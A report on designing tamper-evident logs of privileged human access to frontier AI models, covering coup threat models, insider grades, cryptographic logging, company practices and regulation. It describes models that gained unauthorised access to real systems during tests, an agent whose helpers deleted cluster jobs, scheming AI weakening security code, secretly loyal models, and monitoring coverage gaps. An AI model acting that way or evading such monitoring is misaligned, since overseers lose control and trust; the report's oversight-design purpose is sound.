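# Tamper-Evident Logging of Privileged Human Access to Frontier AI Models

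## Who has privileged access to frontier models, and why record it

A privileged-access log for AI records which people with powers that ordinary customers lack used a model, when they used it, and for what stated purpose. The log is tamper-evident if nobody, including the people who run it, can change or delete an entry without leaving a trace that others can find. It covers a small group of AI company employees, company contractors and partners, and government users. These people get the most capable models first, and with the fewest restrictions.

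*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose models that match the most capable in existence at a given time. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive. A model consists mostly of its weights, a list of possibly trillions of numbers that the training process has adjusted.

A customer who types a question into a chatbot has no direct access to the model's weights, which are stored on clusters of specialised chips in a data centre. The customer's text (the prompt) and the model's answer both pass through an interface that the company controls, where it can check who is asking, refuse the request and record what happened. Companies also train their public models to decline harmful requests, and they run monitoring software on the traffic. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the interface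 and the controls attached to it.

### Levels of access

The mildest form of privileged access is using a model before its public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems, reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before it was released.

Access to a model without guardrails is a bigger step. Stix and colleagues describe research experiments with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, as ordinary industry practice. Anyone with access to such a model can get its full help with any task, including breaking into a network.

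Permission to retrain a model nearly amounts to guardrail-free access, because a short round of further training (fine-tuning) can remove refusals or add new behaviour. Some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune base models freely. The resulting variants are hard to track, and colleagues may reuse one without checking how it was changed. Control of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's text, gives less power than retraining. Still, an employee who could set it freely could tell the model to always act in that employee's own interest.

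Direct access to the weights takes two forms, reading and editing. Most security work aims to stop people from reading the weights to steal them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued on the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that unauthorised editing needs separate attention, because an insider may prefer to alter a model rather than steal it.

Computing power also matters. With more chips, a person can run more copies of a model, run them for longer, or train a new one. Someone with an ordinary model and a very large allocation of chips may deserve more scrutiny than a researcher who sends ten prompts to a model without guardrails.

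Companies publish little about who holds these privileges. Stix and colleagues sketch three patterns: the whole company has access to the model, perhaps along with contractors; only selected teams do; or only a handful of leaders do, in the extreme case the chief executive alone. The narrowest pattern protects best against leaks but worst against abuse by the leaders themselves, since hardly anyone else could notice it.

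Outsiders can have privileged access too. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release and limited it to internal staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security effort including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post from the following weeks, calls the decision sensible but objects that one private company was choosing, by its own criteria, who could defend themselves. Governments can also have privileged access. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* cites reports that the US National Security Agency uses limited-release models to look for exploitable vulnerabilities.

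### The danger that Forethought describes

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued for watching this group. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace those people remove that check. Two of the routes to seizing power that they describe rely on privileged access.

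One risk is exclusive access. A company has good safety reasons to keep dangerous abilities from the public, and later perhaps from most of its employees. The restriction may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability. A head of state could demand the same on grounds of national security. A few people would then have superhuman help with hacking, weapons design or political strategy, and the public would not know how good that help is.

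The other route is a secretly loyal model, which behaves normally and passes its tests while working toward one person's hidden goals. An executive whose AI systems already do the company's research could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it to its successor, and a loyal model could eventually operate inside military systems without any other human knowing.

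All this assumed abilities well beyond the models of April 2025. The forum post on Mythos argues that one path, hacking into autonomous military systems, has since become a near-term worry. On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% but called the number "very made up". His reasons are that he sees few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies and expects them to want somewhat more power than they have.

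Misuse of this kind is seldom recognizable from a single conversation. Lobbying is legal, for example, and a person must find a software flaw before either fixing or exploiting it. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log use systematically and review it afterward, across many sessions, together with information about each user's role and duties. For AI research, where the same request may serve an audit or sabotage, it suggests allowing ambiguous work by default, logging it, and later comparing it with the person's official job. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more sign-offs and get a closer review.

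The proposed rules are stricter for models without guardrails. Staff would use them only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or only with permission from several people. A company could also decline to train such models. If a company withholds a powerful capability from outsiders, the proposal calls for it to share the logs and transcripts with several trusted actors, such as the board, many employees, auditors, regulators, and legislators from more than one party.

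"AI-Enabled Coups" calls for security that holds against even the most senior insiders, but it does not explain how to build a log that meets that standard. Davidson conceded on AXRP that the recommendations were "on a very high level" and that implementation needed much more thought.

### Three grades of insider

A log that catches a nosy employee may be useless against a hostile chief executive, so its designer has to decide early which insiders it must withstand. The US government's definition of insider risk, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes, covers harm through authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes people who are tricked into causing harm as well as those who intend it. For a log, the useful distinction among insiders is how much power they have over the record.

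The first grade is the curious employee, who has legitimate access but uses it for something outside the job, such as asking a guardrail-free model a private question. This employee cannot alter the records, so an ordinary log is enough as long as somebody reads it.

The second grade is the system administrator who can delete files. In a case from outside AI, the Department of Justice alleges that Muneeb Akhter, whom a federal contractor had just fired, deleted about 96 databases of US government information. About a minute after deleting one that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The website devtake reported that on 7 May 2026 a jury convicted his twin brother Sohaib, who had worked for the same contractor, of conspiracy to commit computer fraud. An ordinary log on the same machines offers little protection against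 such an administrator, because the person whose actions it records also controls it.

The third grade is the executive who can order logging switched off and needs no technical skill to do it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows.

A disputed episode at the National Labor Relations Board, a small US agency, illustrates what such an order might look like. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) describes the account of Daniel Berulis, who worked in the agency's IT department. He says that in March 2025, staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, demanded accounts with almost unlimited power to read, copy and alter data. A colleague who suggested making the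 accounts' activity trackable by the agency was told to stay out of DOGE's way. Krebs on Security (2025), reporting on the same complaint, describes a demand to exempt the accounts from network logging. Berulis says he later noticed around 10 gigabytes leaving the network and found that the logs for outbound traffic were missing.

The agency denied that it had given DOGE access and said its own investigation had found no breach. Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined only the period from 16 April to 25 July 2025, to avoid overlapping with an inquiry by the board's inspector general. That inquiry was still open when *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* appeared, more than a year after the events. Whichever side is right, an intact log that neither DOGE nor the agency's managers could alter would have made the dispute over March 2025 much shorter.

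### What a log can do

A log can deter people who know about it, help a reviewer detect misuse, and prove afterwards who did what. How strongly it deters people is an empirical question, and hospitals and police forces have some experience with it. A log does not stop the act it records, so even a perfect one would not have saved any of the 96 databases.

Blocking an act in progress requires controls other than logging, such as two-person approval for access or a cap on computing power. Software can monitor a log in real time and cut off a suspicious session, but then the software does the blocking, and an executive can order it turned off too.

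Against the second and third grades of insider the log needs protection of its own, and three tools from cryptography supply most of it.

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from data of any length, whether a one-line log entry or a whole file of weights. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash. Changing one comma changes about half the bits, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Forethought recommends hashing a model straight after training and keeping the hash in several safe places, so that a later comparison exposes tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want similar checks run regularly on models in service, and note that during training the weights change too often to compare against a fixed hash. A matching hash shows only that the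 data has not changed since the hash was computed, and the data may have been false from the start. An insider who can edit both the log and the stored hash can also hide a change to the log by replacing the old hash with a new one that matches.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the hash of an entry with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the entry, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Someone without the private key cannot forge an entry, and an operator who has signed a statement about the log cannot credibly deny it later. But an administrator who can use the signing key can sign a doctored log that passes the check.

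An append-only log takes new entries at the end and allows no unnoticed change to old ones. The simplest design puts into each entry the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an administrator alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000. The hash of that entry changes, so entry 501 no longer matches it. Repairing entry 501 changes its hash in turn, and the repairs run on to the end of the log. A computer can rewrite all 9,500 later entries very quickly, and the log is then consistent again, except that its final hash is different. An outsider who kept a copy of the old final hash can prove that the history changed. (Merkle trees, which arrange the hashes in branches, make such checks much shorter.)

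A tamper-evident log makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it, much like the seal on a medicine bottle. An administrator can still destroy the log, but cannot hide having done so as long as someone beyond the administrator's reach holds the last hash. Choosing who should hold it is hard. If an executive orders logging to stop, outsiders can notice if they expect regular entries. None of this helps detect access that was never logged.

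### Whether anyone reads it in time

A sceptic could object that logging is pointless because logs only help hold people accountable later, and a successful coup may prevent that. Davidson's account of coups gives this objection some support. On AXRP he drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed through persuasion. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and win if nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the forces can be enough when the rest do not know what their colleagues think. Davidson believes the same would hold for military AI if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the others defaulted to inaction. After such a coup, anyone reviewing the logs would be working for the new government. Forethought also admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power.

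The sceptic is right about the final day of a power grab, but much less so about the months or years before it. A secret loyalty has to pass through training runs, successive models and military procurement before it is useful. This work requires retraining rights, edits to weights and many chips, all of which a log can record. A head of state who dismantles checks from within may need even longer. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where the future leader spent time in jail during the process. A log that others can read also makes seizing power less easy, which matters because, according to Forethought, many people who might try are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance.

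The objection fully applies to a small group that already has sole use of a model with exceptional hacking skills and needs it for one night. A log with a weekly review would be nearly worthless in that case. Only controls that block use matter then, such as requiring a second person to approve each use. The log helps earlier, by showing other people that the group has sole use of the model.

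## What AI companies record today and what the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both log some of what their staff do with frontier models. Neither claims, in the main public documents about its safeguards, that a senior insider could not alter those logs. The European and American rules for frontier AI cover the security of weights and published safety plans, but none of them requires a tamper-evident record of who used a model.

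### Adler's argument

In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (April 2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, concluded from AI companies' public materials that their internal use of AI was largely unmonitored, although staff relied on unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety test results. He wrote that outsiders should assume a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless the company specifically says otherwise.

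Adler worried much more about the AI than about the people using it. He thought an AI company was like a biology lab working with new pathogens, because a model that helps write the company's security code might weaken it and escape. A carmaker, by contrast, can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians outside. At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming (an AI covertly pursuing its own goals) and follow up on what they find. He expected they would soon also need controls that can intervene during a session. The same logs could also expose a human insider, provided they identify the person behind each session.

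A company's silence in public documents is weak evidence that it doesn't log access, since it may log everything and not disclose it to avoid helping anyone evade the monitoring. But Anthropic has published a good deal since then, and its own reports show that Adler was at least partly right.

### What Anthropic does now

By February 2026, Anthropic's risk report had a section on automatic offline monitoring of staff who use Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Offline means that an AI model reads the transcripts afterwards, so it cannot stop anything in progress.

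The company's next risk report, in August, gave figures for how much internal traffic two monitors read. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors cover all the reasoning transcripts from the most common agent tools and a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but well under 1% of most other traffic. About 50 cases a week reach human reviewers, who are AI control researchers and so are looking for misbehaving models. The company may well keep transcripts that no monitor reads, in which case an investigator who already suspects someone could still go back to them.

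The August report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. At the time of the report, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

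Outside contractors' access was a second weak spot. For nearly a year, until April 2026, a setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors who rate its models' answers also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could check for misuse later, and it found nothing of concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut them off within 90 minutes.

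Transcripts are also of little use if nobody reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident dated from April, and that Anthropic did not start reviewing its test transcripts until two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Those cases involved misbehaving models, but a person's misuse could go unnoticed in a log for three months just as easily.

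On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier models as agents. The announcement leaves out some agent use and does not cover ordinary conversations, which can give a person plenty of advice on hacking or political strategy. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, but these may do little to stop an employee who does so deliberately.

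Access to the weights has stricter rules. The August report lists ten controls, including approval by two people, central monitoring for unusual activity and a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version. It also states that its current protections are not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. The ten controls therefore cannot be relied on to stop a hostile executive.

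One new practice comes closer to the cryptography that a tamper-evident log needs. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the signing has already exposed one harmless glitch. Anthropic did this while building a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. Such a check could reveal that somebody had swapped the model for a doctored one, but Anthropic does not describe it as a record of who typed the prompt.

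### The "eyes on everything" goal

The practices above are in force, except where noted, but Anthropic's most ambitious statement about records is a target with a date. It appears in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals the company introduced in February 2026, under the heading "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state for our internal AI development activities".

Anthropic aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and wants AI to analyse them for problems, including security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Its stated reasons include theft and sabotage of its models, and the possibility that insiders or attackers have manipulated the training. The target date is 1 January 2027.

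That date has not changed. Zvi Mowshowitz gave the same date in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his review of the February version, and the goal's text is the same in the May and 19 October versions on Anthropic's site. Other goals did change over those months. The company postponed part of a project on extreme security measures from May to September, retired a goal about keeping its training in line with its published principles, and finished one on testing its own safeguards ahead of time. Anthropic moves goals that it has completed or substantially changed to its *Previous goals* page, which does not include "eyes on everything", so that goal was still open at the October update. Its deadline is now less than four weeks away.

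Missing the goal would not strictly break a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires the roadmap, describes the roadmap's contents as public goals against which the company will grade itself, not hard commitments. Mowshowitz reads the whole policy as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so that outsiders mostly have to trust the company. In the policy, Anthropic plans to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities", but the roadmap's heading describes the company only as "moving toward" this. Under the roadmap's wording, Anthropic could say on 1 January that it had met the goal with only partial coverage.

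The policy sets this plan for the stage when AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which Anthropic thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. For the same stage, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the fullest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that bind all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company's own plans in the policy mention insiders but not the CEO.

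"Critical AI development" is a narrower category than use. It should cover training runs and edits to the weights, the steps in which someone would plant a secret loyalty. It is unclear whether the records would include an executive's conversation with a guardrail-free model about how to outmanoeuvre a regulator, since that is not development. The public roadmap also leaves open who will hold the records and whether an administrator could edit them. Anthropic shares an unredacted version with its board, its full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of its directors, so they may know more.

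Access logs matter more as companies keep stronger models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2 to outsiders. The company's internal records may be the only ones that show who used such a model and how.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes a short table of the company's security measures. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as "multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging". Multi-party approval alone makes it harder to steal or edit the weights unnoticed.

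This describes a current practice, but only in outline. OpenAI does not define "detailed" or explain who must approve access, how long it keeps the logs or who could delete them.

The wording is weaker for staff who reach a model's weights through software instead of handling the files. OpenAI limits this access to authorised personnel, reviews the permissions regularly and monitors the access. It adds that "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged". A log of provisioning, which means granting access, would show that a researcher received permission but not the prompts the researcher sent afterwards. Because OpenAI wrote "may", it has not firmly promised even that log. The framework contains no statement about logging prompts from OpenAI's own staff.

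OpenAI also screens and trains its personnel and monitors for anomalous activity. Outside auditors check its security programme against general standards such as ISO 27001, which cover logging. These audits can establish that a company has ordinary protections for its logs, but they were not designed to test whether the chief executive could have the logs switched off.

The framework's scope explains some of the gaps. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal use, but it covers internal use only for risks that arise when oversight mechanisms are circumvented. Internally, it is mainly concerned with a model that evades its controls, rather than a dishonest executive using an obedient model.

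The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets security goals as general levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. A level indicates how strong an attacker the company aims to withstand, but little about what the company logs.

### What the rules require

Four sets of AI rules are relevant, as is an older US catalogue of security controls that was not written for AI.

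| Rule | Whom it binds | Must a record show which person used the model? | Must the record be tamper-evident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | No, though it calls for monitoring of access to unreleased weights | No |
| EU AI Act, logging articles | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No, with one exception for biometric identification | No |
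| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, above all those with revenue over $500 million | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies and systems run for them | Yes, for the events an agency chooses to log | Yes for high-impact systems, through cryptographic protection |

Among AI rules, the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring records of who has access to models. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Its security chapter treats insiders as a separate threat. Signatories are to monitor access on every device that stores unreleased weights, authorise only the people and software that need access, and audit those authorisations at least every six months. A company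 could probably not do this without recording names. However, a signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims, which are to prevent theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Those aims do not cover misuse by people who are authorised to use the model.

OpenAI's security table follows the Code's headings almost word for word, and OpenAI states that the framework also serves as its public summary for European purposes. OpenAI probably emphasizes weights because it was addressing what the Code requires.

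Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require providers and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and the events to be logged are system events, such as malfunctions. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act specifies that logs must identify people, namely those who verified a match. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when privileged access matters most.

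California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally and how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use. These provisions do not require companies to log prompts. As with the Code, the security provision covers only "unauthorised" actions, so it does little to constrain an executive who can authorise them.

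Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise of logging in that framework has some legal force. OpenAI's framework also serves as its SB 53 framework, which may be one reason it uses "may" and "for example" so often. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a compliance document, separate from the roadmap of voluntary commitments that contains "eyes on everything". According to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, the compliance document dates from December 2025 and covers the protection of weights.

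New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which happens to be Anthropic's target date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to the Californian law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Like the Californian law, it relies on published plans and incident reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. A company with a poor log can therefore comply fully by describing it accurately.

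*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would go further. Each time a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the deployment is safe. The report would include indicators of insider threats, which would mostly go to regulators in confidence. A regulator who received them every few months could at least ask what records they came from.

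### Older controls for audit records

The US government has had better logging rules for ordinary computer systems for years. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires each audit record to show what happened, when and where it happened, the outcome, and the identity of anyone involved. Agencies must also protect their audit records and logging tools against unauthorised access, modification and deletion.

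The requirements are stricter for systems where a breach would do the most harm. The agency must store each system's logs on a separate system, protect their integrity with cryptography, and let only some of its privileged users manage logging. An optional control requires two people to approve the deletion of logs. Under another control, on separation of duties, staff who grant access should not also run the audit functions. If an agency followed all these rules, an administrator who had just deleted a database would find it much harder to clear the logs as well.

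Private AI companies have to follow the catalogue only if they run systems for the government. However, it is not specific to any kind of software, so a company could apply it to a guardrail-free model with few changes.

SP 800-53's controls fall short against the third grade of insider. They allow everyone who carries out the approvals, separation of duties and reviews to work for the same organisation and answer to the same head, and they do not require anyone outside to hold a copy of the log's hash. The National Labor Relations Board, as a federal agency, was subject to these controls in March 2025, but if Daniel Berulis's account is right, an instruction from above overrode them.

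Banerjee and Aarne apply some of the same ideas to AI. They want several people to authorise a new model before it goes into service, and someone independent to verify that the model in service matches the authorised version. The logs should show who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave. A later reviewer can then compare the model's actual behaviour with the intended behaviour, and the approvers cannot easily claim that they meant something else.

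The paper calls for tamper-proof logging of AI infrastructure in general and tamper-proof records of every change to the filters that remove poisoned training data. It does not specifically call for a tamper-proof approval log, although an executive who had forced through a doctored model would want to alter that log first. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write voluntary security frameworks for AI with concrete technical guidance. They concede that many of their measures slow researchers down and that this keeps companies from adopting them.

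## Deciding what each log entry must say

An audit record that meets SP 800-53 identifies the event and the people involved. An investigator of privileged AI access also needs to know which model answered, which safeguards were off, and why the person was using the model.

Below is one complete entry for an invented case. Ana Reyes works for an outside contractor that tests how well models can hack. She has started an AI agent, that agent has started a second one, and the second agent has just sent a prompt to a guardrail-free research model called R-9. (The hashes are shortened.)

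| Field | Specimen value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,210,377 | Which event is this? |
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:07:31 to 14:07:52 UTC, server clock | When? |
| Outcome | Allowed | Did the system permit it? |
| Responsible person | Ana Reyes, ID C-20418 | Who answers for it? |
| Employer | Northgate Evaluations, contract ends 31 January 2027 | Who employs that person? |
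| Credential | Hardware key HK-7731 on laptop LT-5520, last touched 13:58 | What logged in, and how? |
| Agent chain | Reyes → agent A-1 → agent A-3; parent entry 48,210,352 | What made the call, and on whose behalf? |
| Access level | Query only, black-box | What could the user do to the model? |
| Model | R-9, weights hash 7c1e…a940, system prompt hash 03bd…77f2 | Exactly which model answered? |
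| Safeguards | Refusals off, cyber filter off; internet: none requested, none detected | Which protections were off? |
| Declared purpose | Cyber evaluation, project EV-311, ticket 20877 | Why? |
| Purpose check | Ticket open, names Reyes, covers R-9, opened by someone else | Does another record support the reason? |
| Approver | Tomas Okafor, approval AP-6120, valid until 18:00 | Who allowed it? |
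| Emergency | No | Did anyone skip the normal approval? |
| Computing power | 43,100 tokens, 168 chip-seconds | How much? |
| Content | Prompt hash e41a…09c6, output hash 5f90…d3b8, stored in vault 12 | Is a transcript produced later the real one? |

### Person, model and settings

The person and the credential need separate fields because someone may log in with a credential that isn't theirs. The name comes from the staff register, after an identity check, while the credential field records what was used to log in. The employer field lets a reviewer check whether a contract covers the work. The time comes from the server, since users can change the clocks on their own machines. Refused requests get entries too, because someone who keeps trying to reach a model outside their project should be asked why, even if every attempt fails.

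To record the access level, a company could borrow the three-level scheme in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading answers. Grey-box access adds partial views of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, and white-box access includes the weights. The report also distinguishes seven types of access, including querying a model, reading its internals and changing them.

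RUSI designed the scheme for outside evaluators, and it mostly measures how deeply a person can access the model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model's answers are. Reyes has the lowest access level, yet R-9 will help her with anything. Fine-tuning counts as grey-box access, although it comes close to guardrail-free access. The level would therefore mislead a reviewer unless the log entry also recorded the safeguard settings.

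The system should measure those settings wherever possible. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the company was deliberately testing models without cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration at an outside partner connected them to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave a model internet access on purpose. Log entries copied from the test plans would have recorded internet access correctly for the institute's test but not for Anthropic's. The specimen therefore records both the setting Reyes requested and the setting the system detected.

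Each entry should include a hash of the model's weights to identify the exact version. The model's name is too vague, since staff can fine-tune a model without renaming it. The entry should also record tokens and chip time to show the scale of use, so that a thousand parallel copies would stand out even if every other field looked routine.

### Making a declared purpose checkable

American police forces have already tried asking users to give a reason for their searches. Officers in 49 states can search the database of Flock Safety, a company whose cameras record the number plates of passing cars. According to Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*, a force's own search log includes the officer's name, the plate, the number of cameras searched, a reason and a case number. For a long time, officers entered the reason as free text.

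Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by a law firm that is suing over license plate cameras, describes how police in Norfolk, Virginia, logged uninformative reasons for their searches. Officers ran 230,000 searches in two years, and for almost a third of them the stated reason was "cj", "stolen" or "inv". Nobody noticed that one officer kept typing "la la la la".

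Free text decays like this because the form accepts any entry and nobody checks the entries against anything else. People learn the shortest string the form will accept. At an AI company that string would probably be "research" or "testing", which is true for most of the staff, so a dishonest user's entry would look like everybody else's. Free text can also reveal too much. Flock Safety found that officers often typed in sensitive details of active investigations, and it let agencies leave the field out of their public exports.

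Flock then tightened the form. In December 2025 it began making officers choose an offence type from a fixed list, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. A list makes reasons easy to count, but it doesn't make a false reason harder to enter. The more useful step came in August 2026. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your license plate …* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that before running a search, officers will have to enter a code from their force's records system that ties it to a specific case.

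A case code can be checked against a second system that separately records the case and who is working on it, but someone still has to make the comparison. In one set of Flock audit data examined by the Wisconsin Examiner, the case-number column was blank, so its reporters could not tell how often searches were tied to a case. The ACLU points out that the code had been an optional field since July 2025 and that requiring reasons had already failed to prevent abuse.

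Software can do the comparison before it grants access. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management service gives staff administrator rights for a limited time. Its basic format, described in Microsoft's *ticketInfo resource type*, stores the ticket number as plain text, which doesn't show whether the ticket is real. A newer feature, described in Microsoft's *Configure custom extensions for Privileged Identity Management role activation (Preview)*, can send each request to a program that the customer writes. The program looks up the ticket in the company's own systems and can deny the request. It can also collect a project code or check that the person still works at the company.

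For Reyes, such a program would check that the ticket is open, names her and covers using R-9 with its filters off. It should also check that somebody else opened the ticket, so that she can't authorize her own access. An executive can order a subordinate to open one, but that puts a second person's name on a dated document. The entry should include the result of the check because a user can sometimes get in despite failing it. Microsoft's feature, for example, has an audit mode that records the failure but still allows access.

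A valid ticket gives a reviewer a statement, made beforehand, to compare with what Reyes did, though it does not prove that she did the work it describes. The comparison is more useful when the statement is specific. An attack on a real bank clearly falls outside "measure exploit-writing on test set B", but nearly any prompt could count as "research".

### Emergency access

The system sometimes has to allow access without prior approval. For example, a released model might start behaving dangerously while the approver is asleep, and an engineer might need the version without guardrails to find out why. If the system blocks access, the engineer loses hours, and the team will probably set up a shared back-door account for next time.

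The US defence security rule in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must use Privileged Identity Management (PIM)* (2025) accepts that activating an emergency account may bypass normal authorisation, because these accounts are meant to give access quickly. It also warns that disabling them automatically could make it impossible to maintain a system during a crisis. One of Microsoft's sample responses automatically approves an on-call engineer during a severe incident. Flock will let officers override the case-code requirement in an emergency, and the system will flag every override for review.

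An AI company could combine these ideas by letting engineers skip approval in an emergency while still requiring a log entry. The engineer gives a one-line reason and gets access. The entry has "yes" in its emergency field, which opens a review case that only someone outside the engineer's reporting line can close. The engineer has to supply the missing ticket within, say, two working days. Access can last four hours, and the engineer can renew it on the spot, with a new entry each time, so that nobody loses access during a crisis.

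The arrangement matters most for senior people, who can always claim to be in a hurry. It lets them act quickly, and a reviewer can count how often they do so. Ten claimed emergencies in a month would suggest that an executive is avoiding the approval process.

### The borrowed login to Claude Mythos Preview

All of these fields depend on each login being used by the person it was issued to. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview with a contractor's login. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch day* (2026), Anthropic announced the restricted model on 7 April, and Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group in a private Discord channel, which collects information on unreleased models, had gained access on launch day and had used the model regularly since.

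One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to work out where the model was. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

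Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. When VKTR covered the case, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had cut off their access or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. The contractors described earlier, who obtained a key to Mythos Preview through a flaw, may have been part of the same episode.

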